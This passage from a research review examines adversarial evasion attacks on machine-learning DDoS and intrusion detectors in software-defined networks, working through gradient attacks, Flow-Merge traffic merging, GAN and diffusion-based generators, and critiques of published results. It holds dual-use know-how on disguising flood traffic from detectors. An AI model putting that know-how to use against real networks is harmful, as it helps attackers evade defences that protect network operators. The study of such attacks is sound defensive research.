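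Ganesan and Sarac's other models partly support this explanation. When they removed bytes per second from the features, accuracy on the slower flood rose from 43.7% to 99.2% for the support vector machine and from 43.2% to 91.3% for the logistic regression. The flood therefore seems to have evaded these two models mainly through its byte rate. But the random forest stayed at about 45%, and recovered only when they also removed total bytes, destination bytes and bytes per packet. The support vector machine fell back to 43.7% when they removed total bytes along with the byte rate. Small changes to the features determined whether a model caught nearly everything or almost nothing, which suggests that none of these models had learned a stable description of a SYN flood.

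Guessing which alteration to use is risky for an attacker, because four of the seven failed against three of the four models. An attacker who assumed that a more thorough disguise would be safer would have chosen "stealth", and all three of those models would have detected the attack.

### Why nearest neighbours held up better

Ibitoye and colleagues take the result as evidence that clustering algorithms are more robust than other kinds of machine learning. But k-nearest neighbours is not a clustering algorithm, because it needs labelled examples and clustering works on unlabelled records. The way it compares a new record with those examples probably explains the result.

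A hypothetical dataset has three features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: packet rate, packet size and the amount of return traffic. The flood records in the training data lie around (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the benign ones around (0.2, 0.6, 1). If the attacker slows the flood to a normal rate, its record becomes (0.2, 0.1, 0). A model that relies almost entirely on packet rate will label it benign. K-nearest neighbours will still label it malicious, because the record is 0.70 from the flood examples and 1.12 from the benign ones. If the attacker also adds return traffic, the record becomes (0.2, 0.1, 1), which is 1.22 from the flood examples and 0.50 from the benign ones, so k-nearest neighbours also labels it benign.

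In this example, the attacker has to change several features together to get far enough from the known floods, which fits the finding that only one combination did much harm. But this protection depends on the scale of the features, and would probably be weaker in a detector that does not rescale them, like that of Amaral and colleagues.

Later evidence also counts against k-nearest neighbours having a general advantage. Alatwi and Morisset describe a 2020 experiment in which Khamaiseh and colleagues attacked SDN detectors by altering the packet rate and how quickly the source addresses changed, and the recall of k-nearest neighbours fell from 96% to 8%. Its good performance against Hydra therefore seems specific to those three changes and that training data. Ganesan and Sarac's rerun cannot confirm this because it left out k-nearest neighbours.

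### How far the result reaches

Alatwi and Morisset fairly criticise the study for covering only one type of attack, the SYN flood, but the problem also affects other floods. When Khamaiseh and colleagues tested four kinds, including UDP and ICMP floods, detection performance fell by more than 90% across all their classifiers. All of these attacks rely on volume, which is easy to adjust. Neither experiment provides much evidence about attacks such as password guessing or data theft, which leave different traces.

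The choice of features is a more serious limitation. The 12 features include no counts of TCP flags, even though the defining sign of a SYN flood, and the one thing the attacker cannot disguise, is a large number of SYN packets without completed connections. Nearly all the features measure amounts and rates of traffic, which an attacker can change. A detector that counted flags might have resisted all three changes, but it would have needed more than OpenFlow's standard counters. The fall to 0% is therefore strong evidence against detectors that rely on simple traffic totals, but weaker evidence against detectors in general.

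How much the attacker needs to know is also open to interpretation. Alatwi and Morisset classify the original attack as black-box and Ganesan and Sarac's as white-box, although both used Hydra. "Grey-box" would be a better description of an attacker who guesses that the detector measures rate, size and direction. None of the three changes requires access to the model, which makes the result more worrying than a white-box attack with the same success rate. But a real attacker would find it harder to learn which changes work, because they would not see Neptune's output as Hydra's user did.

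Finally, the classifiers had not been trained on altered floods. Aiken and Scott-Hayward recommended ways to harden classifiers against the attacks they demonstrated, and Scott-Hayward later worked with Abdelaty and colleagues on a detector trained with adversarial examples. Ganesan and Sarac instead combined several models that used different reduced sets of features. In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection using Ensemble Classifiers in P4 Data Plane* (2025), they ran such a combination on programmable software switches and reported 97% to 99% accuracy across all the types of evasion they tested.

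## Do attacks designed for images work on flow statistics?

Aiken and Scott-Hayward chose their changes to the flood by hand. Other researchers let an algorithm choose, usually one from image recognition. *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks* (2020) uses five such algorithms against intrusion detectors and notes that their inventors designed and tested all five on image classifiers. These algorithms can easily fool a neural network that reads flow statistics if the attacker can edit the statistics directly. It is much less clear that they would help an attacker who has to send real packets.

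### Six ways to compute a change

All six methods below rely on a gradient, a list with one number per feature showing how fast the model's output changes as that feature increases. Computing it normally requires the trained model, so these are white-box attacks. As before, *x* is the original record and *d* is the change. The correct label is *y*. The loss, *J*(*x*, *y*), is close to zero when the model confidently gives the correct label and grows as the model moves towards a wrong one. ∇*J* is the gradient of the loss.

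The fast gradient method takes a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*))

The sign function turns each number in the gradient into +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the same amount, ε. Of all changes that move no feature by more than ε, this one lowers the model's support for the correct label the most, as far as a single gradient can predict. According to the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, the method comes from Goodfellow and colleagues (2015).

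Projected gradient descent (PGD), which came up earlier in the work of Sheatsley and colleagues, takes many smaller steps of size α:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

It minimises the same support for the correct label but recomputes the gradient after every step. The function *P* returns a feature to the limit if it has moved more than ε from its original value.

The momentum iterative method also takes many steps, but each one follows a running total of the gradients so far:

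*g*ₜ₊₁ = μ*g*ₜ + ∇*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*) / ‖∇*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*)‖₁

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + α · sign(*g*ₜ₊₁)

This attack also minimises the model's support for the correct label within the limit ε. The parameter μ sets the weight given to earlier gradients. Averaging gradients over steps makes the change to the input depend less on the quirks of one model, which should help it transfer to other models.

DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and ElasticNet have no fixed limit. They look for a small change that works. DeepFool minimises the straight-line length of the change, ‖*d*‖₂, on the condition that the label changes. For a linear detector with score *s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* lists the weights of the features, the answer is exact:

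*d* = −*s*(*x*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖₂²

A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear near the current record, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the squared length of the change and the correct label's remaining lead:

minimise ‖*d*‖₂² + *c* · *g*(*x* + *d*)

Here *g* is the model's raw score for the correct label minus its highest raw score for any other label. It stops falling once another label leads by a margin the attacker chooses. The constant *c* sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the model relative to keeping the change small.

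ElasticNet minimises the same sum plus a penalty on the total of all the individual changes:

minimise *c* · *g*(*x* + *d*) + β‖*d*‖₁ + ‖*d*‖₂²

The extra term favours changing only a few features. That could matter more for network traffic than for images, since an attacker may control only some of the traffic's features.

### One step on a small detector

Suppose a linear detector uses three features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: packet rate (*r*), packet size (*p*) and return traffic (*q*). It computes a score and labels the record malicious if the score is above zero:

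*s* = 4*r* − 2*p* − *q* − 1

A flood with *r* = 0.8, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1 scores 3.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 − 1 = 1.7, so the detector labels it malicious.

A common loss for such a detector is *J* = ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is the score. Its gradient at this record is −*w*/(1 + e¹·⁷), or about (−0.62, +0.31, +0.15). The signs are (−1, +1, +1), so the fast gradient method lowers the packet rate and raises the other two features, each by ε. With ε = 0.3, the record becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and its score is 2.0 − 1.0 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4, so the detector now labels it benign.

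The other methods would reach the boundary differently:

| Record | Packet rate | Packet size | Return traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| Fast gradient, ε = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Fast gradient, ε = 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.4 |
| DeepFool | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.0 |
| ElasticNet with a large β | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0 |

DeepFool moves each feature in proportion to its weight and stops at the boundary (in practice, slightly past it). ElasticNet with a large β changes only packet rate, the feature with the largest weight.

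A fast gradient step lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. The sum grows with the number of features, so a much smaller change to each feature may be enough to flip the label when a detector has 77 of them. An image has thousands of pixels, which helps explain why changes too small to see can fool an image classifier.

The step size means something different for traffic, though. If the longest flow in a dataset lasted 100 seconds, a step of 0.3 would add or subtract 30 seconds. Adding 30 seconds to a half-second flow would make it about 60 times longer, and subtracting 30 seconds would give it a negative duration unless the experimenter set a lower limit.

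### Five image attacks on an SDN detector

*Examining the Robustness of Learning-Based DDoS Detection in Software Defined Networks* (Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues, 2019) tried all of these methods except the fast gradient method on a detector for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. In these attacks, many machines flood a target at once.

Niyaz, Sun and Javaid (2016) collected the data for *A Deep Learning Based DDoS Detection System in Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*. They recorded 72 hours of traffic on a home wireless network with about 12 devices and used the first 48 hours as normal traffic. They mixed the last 24 hours with floods from a separate laboratory network, where 10 machines attacked five victims, and replayed the traffic through a small SDN.

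Abusnaina and colleagues kept 34,717 of the dataset's 115,727 records for testing. Each record summarises many flows over 60 seconds using 68 features, of which 34 are for TCP, 20 for UDP and 14 for ICMP. Some features are counts, such as the number of incoming TCP flows or of distinct source addresses. Others are ratios and averages, such as the share of flows with the SYN flag or the number of packets per flow. Still others measure how evenly the traffic is spread over addresses and ports.

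The detector was a convolutional neural network, a design that also comes from image recognition. It slides small filters along its input, and here each filter covered three neighbouring values at a time. This suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. The order of the 68 traffic statistics was mostly arbitrary, but one version of the network still separated attacks from normal traffic with 99.83% accuracy. Another version distinguished between normal traffic and seven types of DDoS attack with 96.05% accuracy.

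The table shows the share of records, in per cent, that each version labelled wrongly under attack:

| Method | Two-class detector | Eight-class detector |
|---|---|---|
| ElasticNet | 99.84 | 97.13 |
| PGD | 99.76 | 99.26 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.92 | 95.24 |
| Momentum iterative | 93.65 | 88.57 |
| DeepFool | 62.78 | 47.14 |

These rates also count normal records that the detector came to label malicious, so they are not evasion rates. Normal records made up 61% of the test set. If Abusnaina and colleagues attacked the whole set, ElasticNet left only about 56 records correctly labelled, so its evasion rate must have been above 99%. By the same reasoning, the momentum method's evasion rate was at least 84%, and DeepFool's could have been anywhere from 5% to 100%.

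In the eight-class results, DeepFool changed the labels of between 70% and 90% of the records of each attack type. Its overall rate was only 47%, so it must have changed the labels of about a quarter of the normal records. It therefore seems to have worked much better on attacks than the overall rate suggests, although the new label could be another type of attack, which would still raise an alarm.

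Abusnaina and colleagues attribute DeepFool's lower success rate to its search for the smallest change, but this explanation seems incomplete. DeepFool has no limit on the size of the change and continues until the label changes or it runs out of steps, so it should rarely fail against a network it can inspect. In experiments by Alhussien and colleagues, it nearly always succeeded before they applied validity rules. A problem in the software or its settings could have caused the lower rate.

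### Why the altered flows were unrealistic

Despite the high rates, Abusnaina and colleagues concluded that these attacks do not apply to SDN detectors in practice, because no real traffic would produce the altered records.

One of their reasons is that image attacks treat dependent features as independent. For example, three of the 68 features are the shares of incoming flows that use TCP, UDP and ICMP. If these are the only protocols in the traffic, the shares must add up to 1. A full fast gradient step moves each share up or down by ε, so their sum changes by ε or 3ε and can't stay at 1. Methods that take many steps could in principle land on a valid combination, but nothing in their formulas steers them towards one.

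Their other reason is that the altered traffic may no longer work as an attack. An algorithm that checks only the label could change a flood's record to show zero packets.

Abusnaina and colleagues base this argument on the design of the methods and do not report how many of their altered records were invalid. Later counts by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues and by Grini and colleagues support the argument. Abusnaina and colleagues then designed their own attack, Flow-Merge, which combines the statistics of a malicious record with those of a benign one to keep the features consistent.

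The 99.84% figure therefore suggests that the network's decision boundary lies close to most records in at least one direction. But an attacker who can send only valid traffic may not be able to move a record in that direction.

### The same attacks on three datasets

Six years later, Yasarathna and Le-Khac (2025), in *SoK: Systematic Analysis of Adversarial Threats Against Deep Learning Approaches*, ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. They trained one convolutional design on three public datasets, using 78 features from CICIDS2017, 77 from InSDN and 39 from CICIoT2023, which contains traffic from connected devices. After rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 and training the models, they ran every attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox with its default settings.

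The table gives the detector's accuracy in per cent and the range of running times across the three datasets. The membership inference attack, which works differently, comes later.

| Attack | CICIDS2017 | InSDN | CICIoT2023 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.23 | 99.52 | 99.64 | – |
| Fast gradient | 97.23 | 64.10 | 83.88 | 11–19 |
| Fast gradient, transferred | 97.37 | 72.19 | 83.79 | 15–26 |
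| Carlini-Wagner | 93.45 | 78.53 | 79.60 | 6,802–8,116 |
| DeepFool | 94.11 | 92.04 | 94.79 | 326–6,324 |
| Poisoning | 96.36 | 94.17 | 97.04 | 0.2–0.5 |

Most of these drops are far smaller than those of 2019. Carlini-Wagner made the earlier two-class detector mislabel 98.92% of records, but the InSDN detector still labelled 78.53% correctly under the same attack. On InSDN, Carlini-Wagner did less damage than a single fast gradient step, although it has no limit on the size of the change and took about 400 times as long. This suggests that its search ended too early, so the smaller drops don't show that detectors had become more robust.

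The default settings are a plausible cause. According to its documentation, the toolbox runs Carlini-Wagner for 10 iterations per value of *c* by default, whereas Abusnaina and colleagues used 200. The networks' final layer may also have weakened both Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. It outputs probabilities, which barely respond to small changes in the features when a network is almost certain of a label, so the gradient is of little use to the attack. Either way, the 92% to 95% accuracy under DeepFool is probably due more to a weak attack than to a strong detector.

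The fast gradient method has the opposite problem. Its default step of 0.3 changes 77 features at once, each by 30% of its range. This is a large change, although Yasarathna and Le-Khac describe the method as needing only "minimal perturbations". Their summary of the threat model marks the attack as satisfying domain constraints, but its formula contains no such constraints, and they describe no check on the altered records.

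Yasarathna and Le-Khac also judge the attacks' practicality by their running times, considering the fast gradient method a serious real-time threat and Carlini-Wagner too slow. But the times cover whole batches of records. If they attacked the full test set, which was 15% of each dataset, Carlini-Wagner took only about 0.15 to 0.22 seconds per record on their server. A patient attacker could easily wait that long. A bigger obstacle is that many flow statistics can be computed only after the flow ends, when its packets can no longer be changed. The attacker would have to plan the whole flow in advance and then make the network produce the planned statistics, and neither attack helps with that.

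The transfer result would matter most to an outsider who has no access to the detector. On InSDN, examples made on another model caused a drop of 27.33 percentage points, about three quarters of the drop from the direct attack. On CICIoT2023, the two drops were almost identical. Yasarathna and Le-Khac do not describe the other model. If it was a second copy of the same network trained on the same data, the result would be little evidence about an outsider who has to guess both the network and the data.

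The poisoning results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Accuracy fell by 1.87 to 5.35 points, but the paper does not report how much of the training data was altered. The running time of less than half a second is almost certainly too short to include retraining the detector.

### Why did InSDN fare so badly?

The fast gradient method lowered the detector's score by 35.42 points on InSDN but only 1.00 on CICIDS2017. Yasarathna and Le-Khac attribute the difference mainly to the datasets' features. They argue that InSDN's detailed, SDN-specific features give the detector a high-dimensional input that is easy to disturb. They add that InSDN's features are less redundant, its classes lie closer together, and its many protocol-specific attributes may have led the model to overfit.

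The feature list does not support the main part of this explanation. InSDN's creators computed its features with CICFlowMeter, according to University College Dublin's description of the data, *SDN Evaluation Dataset (InSDN)*. The features of CIC-IDS2017 came from the same tool, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*. *SDNGuardStack* (2026), which trains a detector on InSDN, describes the dataset's numerical features as ordinary flow statistics, such as packet counts, byte rates and durations. Only the network on which the creators recorded the traffic is specific to SDNs. The mistake in the explanation is surprising because Le-Khac created the dataset with Elsayed and Jurcut (*InSDN*, 2020).

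The number of features does not predict the damage. The detector used 77 features from InSDN and 78 from CICIDS2017. The drop on CICIoT2023, with only 39 features, was 15.76 points, between the drops on the other two datasets.

The suggestion that the classes lie closer together is more plausible, and DeepFool could have been used to test it. The length of DeepFool's change to a record estimates the record's distance from the boundary, so consistently shorter changes on InSDN would have been good evidence, but Yasarathna and Le-Khac report only the accuracy. Overfitting is also possible, but 99.52% accuracy on separate test records gives no sign of it, at least for unaltered traffic from the same recordings.

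A simpler explanation may be that the detector mistook one type of attack for another, which also lowers accuracy. Yasarathna and Le-Khac list four classes for InSDN: DDoS, denial of service from a single source, botnet traffic and normal traffic. These classes have 244,146 records in total, but the paper reports using 342,275. The difference of 98,129 is exactly the number of probe records (mostly scans for open ports and services) in the dataset. The detector therefore probably learned probes as a fifth class, and 80% of its records were attacks.

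If the fast gradient method had made the detector label every probe as a denial-of-service attack, accuracy would have fallen by 28.7 points even with no attack passing as benign, so the true evasion rate could be anywhere from very low to quite high. For CICIDS2017, Yasarathna and Le-Khac do not report how many of the 250,000 records they used were malicious. If few were, a one-point drop in accuracy could accompany a much higher evasion rate.

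Rescaling could also contribute to the difference. A step of 0.3 covers 30% of the range between the smallest and largest values in each dataset, so a few extreme flows can stretch the range and make the step very large for typical traffic. The altered records may lie far from anything in the training data, where a neural network's labels are somewhat arbitrary. A fair comparison of the datasets would require a separate evasion rate for each and changes of similar size in packets, bytes and seconds.

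### The drop of 48.4%

The paper's abstract reports that adversarial attacks reduced accuracy by up to 48.4%, and attributes the largest drop to membership inference. But membership inference cannot make the detector less accurate, because it changes neither the traffic nor the model. The attacker queries the model and studies its answers to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems lists this under *Infer Training Data Membership* and describes it as a threat to privacy.

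The number is probably the attack's own score. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox module for membership inference returns a guess for each record, 1 for a member of the training data and 0 for a non-member. Comparing these guesses with the truth gives an accuracy, which someone could easily place in the same table as the detector's accuracy. These are the paper's figures for membership inference, in per cent:

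| Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 93.70 | 99.99 | 93.70 |
| InSDN | 51.12 | 99.99 | 51.12 |
| CICIoT2023 | 73.59 | 73.59 | 99.99 |

These figures make little sense as scores for the detector. If it had mislabelled almost half of the InSDN records, precision would have fallen in the classes it wrongly assigned them to, and an average precision of 99.99% would be nearly impossible. In every other result in the paper, recall equals accuracy, as it must when recall is averaged over classes weighted by their size, but for CICIoT2023 the two differ by 26 points.

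The figures fit a yes-or-no test in which every record was a member of the training data. Every guess of "member" would then be correct, so precision would be 100% and accuracy would equal recall. The CICIoT2023 row also fits if someone swapped its precision and recall.

On this reading, the attack recognised about 51% of the InSDN records, 74% of the CICIoT2023 records and 94% of the CICIDS2017 records. A higher score would mean a worse leak, so InSDN would be the least exposed dataset, although Yasarathna and Le-Khac call it the most vulnerable. Even 94% would not establish a leak, because a program that labelled every record "member" would score 100% on such a test.

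The 48.4 points are the detector's original accuracy on InSDN, 99.52%, minus the 51.12%. Without this comparison, the largest drop in the paper is 35.42 points, which the fast gradient method caused using records that may not correspond to any possible traffic.

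## How can altered traffic remain valid traffic?

Abusnaina and colleagues designed Flow-Merge, an alternative to image attacks that combines two records of real traffic. Other researchers have trained neural networks to generate plausible records, first using generative adversarial networks and more recently diffusion models. All of these methods work on features, so whether any packets could produce the resulting records depends on what each method holds fixed.

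### Adding benign traffic to an attack

Flow-Merge takes the record of an attack and a "mask", a record from the class that the attacker wants the detector to report. For evasion, the mask is a benign record. The method estimates the record the detector would have computed if both sets of packets had crossed the network together.

Counts, such as the number of incoming TCP flows, are simply added (*z* = *x* + *y*). Ratios are averaged, with more weight for the record that contains more traffic:

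*z* = [*n*/(*n* + *m*)]*x* + [*m*/(*n* + *m*)]*y*

Here *x* is the feature's value in the attack record, *y* is its value in the mask, and *n* and *m* are the amounts of relevant-protocol traffic in the record and the mask. Abusnaina and colleagues define *n* and *m* as numbers of packets when they give the formula, but use flows in their example.

Suppose the attack consists of 100 TCP flows, 90% of them one-sided, and the mask consists of 300, 10% of them one-sided. Then *n* = 100, *m* = 300, *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.1, so *z* = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. Counting the flows directly gives the same answer, since 90 + 30 = 120 of the 400 are one-sided.

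The main advantage of this approach is that the attacker only adds traffic. Every packet of the flood is still there, so the flood should do as much damage as before. However, at three benign flows for each attack flow, hiding the 11,300-flow flood that Amaral and colleagues recorded would take another 33,900 flows. Some of the added traffic is also outside the attacker's control, because the features include outgoing flows, which other machines would have to send.

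Abusnaina and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, but the formula uses no gradients. An attacker with the feature list and a recording of benign traffic could compute the same merged record, although without feedback they would not know which masks work.

### Where the formula differs from a real merge

Abusnaina and colleagues merged features without ever sending merged packets. They say this calculation simulates an actual merge, which is right for the one-sided flows above but wrong for several other features.

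The protocol shares are one example. Suppose an attack has 100 TCP flows and 100 UDP flows, the mask has 300 TCP flows and nothing else, and every flow has the same number of packets:

| Feature | Attack | Mask | Real merge | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP flows | 100 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| UDP flows | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| TCP share of flows | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| UDP share of flows | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
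| Sum of shares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.375 |

The formula weights the TCP share by TCP traffic and the UDP share by UDP traffic, but both are shares of all flows. Weighting both by total flows (200 and 300) would give the correct values. As published, the formula breaks the same rule about shares as the image attacks do, though the experiment's code may have handled this case differently.

Entropy, which measures how evenly traffic is spread over addresses or ports, causes a similar problem. Source-address entropy is zero when all flows come from one address. If an attack from one address is merged with an equal number of benign flows from another, the real entropy is 1 bit, but averaging the two records' entropies gives zero. The merged record then has two source addresses but an entropy that is possible only with one. Adding the two records' counts of distinct values can also give the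 wrong total, because any value that appears in both is counted twice.

Merging two packet recordings and recomputing the features would avoid all of these errors. It would also show whether the evasion rates depend on values that real traffic cannot have, which is unclear from the published results.

### What Flow-Merge achieved

The two-class detector missed less than 0.4% of unaltered attacks, so almost all of the evasion in the following table is due to the merging. Abusnaina and colleagues chose masks in which TCP, UDP or ICMP dominated:

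| Main protocol | Malicious records labelled benign | Benign records labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| UDP | 81.8% | 11.2% |
| ICMP | 93.9% | 10.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, Flow-Merge makes the detector label 100% of benign flows as malicious. This is a false-alarm rate, rounded up from the right-hand column, and it applies only to TCP. The evasion rates are in the middle column.

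Whether the right-hand column shows errors is also debatable. To get a benign record classified as malicious, Flow-Merge merges it with an attack record. The merged record represents traffic that contains an attack, so "malicious" is arguably the correct label. That label could still matter if it led a controller to block an innocent user whose traffic happened to share a record with the attack.

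The formula is symmetric, so merging an attack with a benign mask gives the same record as merging the benign traffic with the attack. Yet with TCP the detector nearly always reported the class of the mask, whichever class that was, probably because the masks contained much more traffic than the records they were merged with. If so, the evasion rate depends mainly on how much benign traffic the attacker adds, but the paper does not report the size of the masks. An evasion rate of 98.6% would be alarming if the attacker had to double the traffic, but much less so if they had to multiply it by 50.

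Abusnaina and colleagues attribute the difference between protocols to the data, in which TCP makes up about 66% of flows. Another possible explanation, based on the formula, is that a mostly UDP mask barely changes the TCP features, which are half of the 68 features.

The eight-class detector, which also names the type of attack, did worse. It labelled every record of all seven attack types benign with TCP masks, and at least 98.9% of each type with the other masks. In a two-page companion paper, *Examining the Security of DDoS Detection Systems in Software Defined Networks*, Abusnaina, Nyang and colleagues (2019) use this result for a second "100%" claim, about malicious flows labelled benign.

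Flow-Merge could almost never make the eight-class detector mistake a TCP attack for a UDP attack. This makes sense, because adding UDP traffic does not remove the TCP traffic. Flow-Merge worked best when the target class was normal traffic or the attack type that combines all three protocols, since records of both can contain any mixture of protocols. An image attack that edits features freely would not face this limit, so the failure suggests that Flow-Merge respects at least one real constraint.

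### How a generator learns to evade

Flow-Merge applies the same formula to every record. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns its own way of altering them. It consists of two neural networks, a generator that produces records and a discriminator that judges them. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator learns to tell generated records from real ones. For a black-box attack on an intrusion detector, researchers commonly have it learn to imitate the detector instead:

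1. The generator receives a malicious record and some random numbers, and proposes a new value for each feature.
2. The program restores the original values of the features that have to stay fixed.
3. The detector labels the resulting records, along with some benign ones.
4. The discriminator adjusts its weights to reproduce the detector's labels.
5. The generator adjusts its weights so that the discriminator will judge more of its records benign.

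The attacker needs the discriminator because a black-box detector returns only labels, without the gradients that would show which way to change a feature. The discriminator is the attacker's own neural network, so its gradients are available. It is useful only to the extent that it agrees with the real detector, and it needs many labels to learn from. Automatic blocking makes those labels hard to collect.

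If *k* is a list with 1 for each fixed feature and 0 for each free one, the second step is:

*x*′ = *k* · *x* + (1 − *k*) · *G*(*x*, *r*)

where *G* is the generator, *r* is the random input and the multiplication is feature by feature.

The features in *k* depend on the attack. For a SYN flood, they would include the protocol and the number of SYN packets. For Slowloris, the gaps between packets have to stay below the server's timeout. Researchers call these the attack's functional features, and holding them fixed is meant to keep the attack working.

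Fixing some features does not ensure that the record stays consistent. If the attacker fixes the packet and byte totals but leaves the mean packet size free, the generator can produce a mean that doesn't match the totals, as in the earlier padding example. Nothing steers the generator away from such impossible records unless the detector happens to label them malicious or the designer adds a rule against them.

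Choosing the functional features is also difficult. *Polymorphic Adversarial Cyberattacks Using WGAN* selects them with Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP), a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's output. But a feature can be important to a model without being necessary for the attack. If every flood in a dataset uses the same packet size, a model may rely on that size, although a flood with larger packets would work just as well. The opposite error is worse for the attacker, because if the attack needs a feature that the model doesn't use, this method would leave the feature free to change, and changing it could break the attack.

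### GAN attacks on SDN detectors

SDN-GAN adds the intrusion detector to the usual generator and discriminator as a source of feedback. According to *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025), a survey, conventional models detected 81% to 85% of attacks before SDN-GAN altered the traffic and as few as 7% afterwards. A random forest had the best accuracy under attack, at 53%.

A detection rate of 7% means an evasion rate of 93%, but the models were not strong detectors to begin with, since they missed 15% to 19% of ordinary attacks. The traffic came from a DDoS attack that the research organisation CAIDA recorded in 2007. According to the survey, traffic this old may not resemble traffic from newer networks or attack techniques.

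A group at the University of Information Technology (UIT) in Vietnam has published a series of GAN attacks aimed at SDNs. *DIGFuPAS* (2021) attacks detectors as black boxes and keeps the functional features fixed. It uses a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which addresses a common problem in training. An ordinary discriminator answers something close to yes or no, and once it becomes very accurate, small changes to a record hardly affect its answer, so the generator cannot tell what to improve. A WGAN's discriminator gives each record a score instead, and learns to make the average scores of the two groups as different as possible:

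maximise mean *D*(benign) − mean *D*(malicious)

Limiting how steeply *D* can change keeps its scores from growing without bound and gives the generator a useful gradient to learn from.

The UIT group tested the system on NSL-KDD and CICIDS2018, and used CICIDS2017 in a related paper, *Strengthening IDS against Evasion Attacks with GAN-based Adversarial Samples in SDN-enabled network*. A follow-up, *Investigating on the Robustness of Flow-based Intrusion Detection System against Adversarial Samples* (2023), compared three generators on CICIDS2018 and InSDN. Two were versions of WGAN that penalise *D* when its slope differs from 1, and one of these used separate learning rates for the two networks. The third was AdvGAN, whose generator produces a change to add to the record.

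The group reports that the detectors misclassified its altered records, but does not state in its abstracts how much detection fell. The abstracts are therefore evidence that such attacks can work, but not of how serious the attacks are. Of the four datasets, only InSDN was recorded on an SDN. In the other experiments, "SDN-enabled" describes where the group intends the detector to run, and the attacks would be the same on a conventional network.

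*A Robust Machine Learning Based IDS Design Against Adversarial Attacks in SDN* (Sarıkaya, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Middle East Technical University in Turkey, also uses GANs to produce adversarial attack data, mainly to test a new detector called RAIDS. Its abstract likewise gives no detection rates.

Outside SDNs, Zolbayar (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, made validity an explicit aim. NIDSGAN has to satisfy constraints on network features and learn the detector's behaviour without access to its internals or training data. Its attacks succeeded 70% of the time on average against logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours. That is well below SDN-GAN's best result, as one might expect with stricter constraints, but the two used different data and detectors, so the gap is weak evidence of how much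 the constraints reduce success.

### Making a record look natural

*NetDiffuser* aims to produce records that resemble real data so closely that even a filter built to catch adversarial examples will pass them. It first decides which features it may change. It calculates the correlation *r* between every pair of features and converts it to a distance:

*d* = √(2(1 − *r*))

NetDiffuser groups features that rise and fall together into clusters. It treats features outside the clusters as relatively independent and changes only those. These were 30 of 77 features in CICIDS2017, 27 of 78 in CICDDoS2019 (a dataset of DDoS attacks) and 16 of 39 in UNSW-NB15.

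An automatic choice saves manual work and can be repeated on a new dataset, but correlation is a poor guide to validity. If all traffic is either TCP or UDP, the two shares always add up to 1, so *r* = −1 and the method gives them the largest possible distance, *d* = 2, even though each share determines the other. The paper gives the smallest forward packet length as an example of an independent feature. It may be only weakly correlated with the mean forward packet length, but it still cannot exceed that mean.

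The second component is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic data. Training starts by adding random noise to real records in many small steps:

*x*ₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · *x*ₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · *u*

Here *u* is random noise and βₜ sets how much of it each step adds. If βₜ were 0.02 at every step, the original record's weight would be 0.36 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. The network learns to reverse these steps one at a time.

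To make an adversarial example, NetDiffuser adds noise to a record and then removes it in steps. After each step, it checks the detector's label. If the label is still correct, it slightly changes the permitted features in the direction that increases the detector's loss, using an image attack such as the fast gradient method or PGD. The next step then moves the record towards typical traffic and smooths out changes that look odd. Finding the direction requires the detector's gradients, so the tested version is a white-box attack.

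The adversarial changes are limited to permitted features to protect those the attack may depend on, but the diffusion model's denoising rebuilds the entire record, including the protected features. If the noise leaves no structure in the record, as the paper describes, the new record would have little to do with the old one. A record of a flood could become a record of an ordinary download, and a detector would be right to label it benign.

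The results suggest that rebuilt records did not always lose their original class. On the balanced CICDDoS2019 data, one detector gave 97% of the rebuilt records their original label, whereas unrelated records would match only about half the time. But in the experiments where accuracy fell to 60–80%, some of the apparent evasion could be attacks that turned into harmless traffic.

### What the success rate measures

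NetDiffuser's headline result is a success rate up to 29.93 percentage points higher than that of the standard attacks. The evaluation puts a filter called MANDA in front of the detector to remove suspected adversarial examples. It defines success as the relative fall in accuracy from before the attack to after the filtering. The table compares the plain fast gradient method with the NetDiffuser version of it, in per cent:

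| Dataset and detector | Attack | Accuracy before | Under attack | After filtering | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, one hidden layer | Fast gradient | 89.12 | 16.43 | 62.23 | 30.18 |
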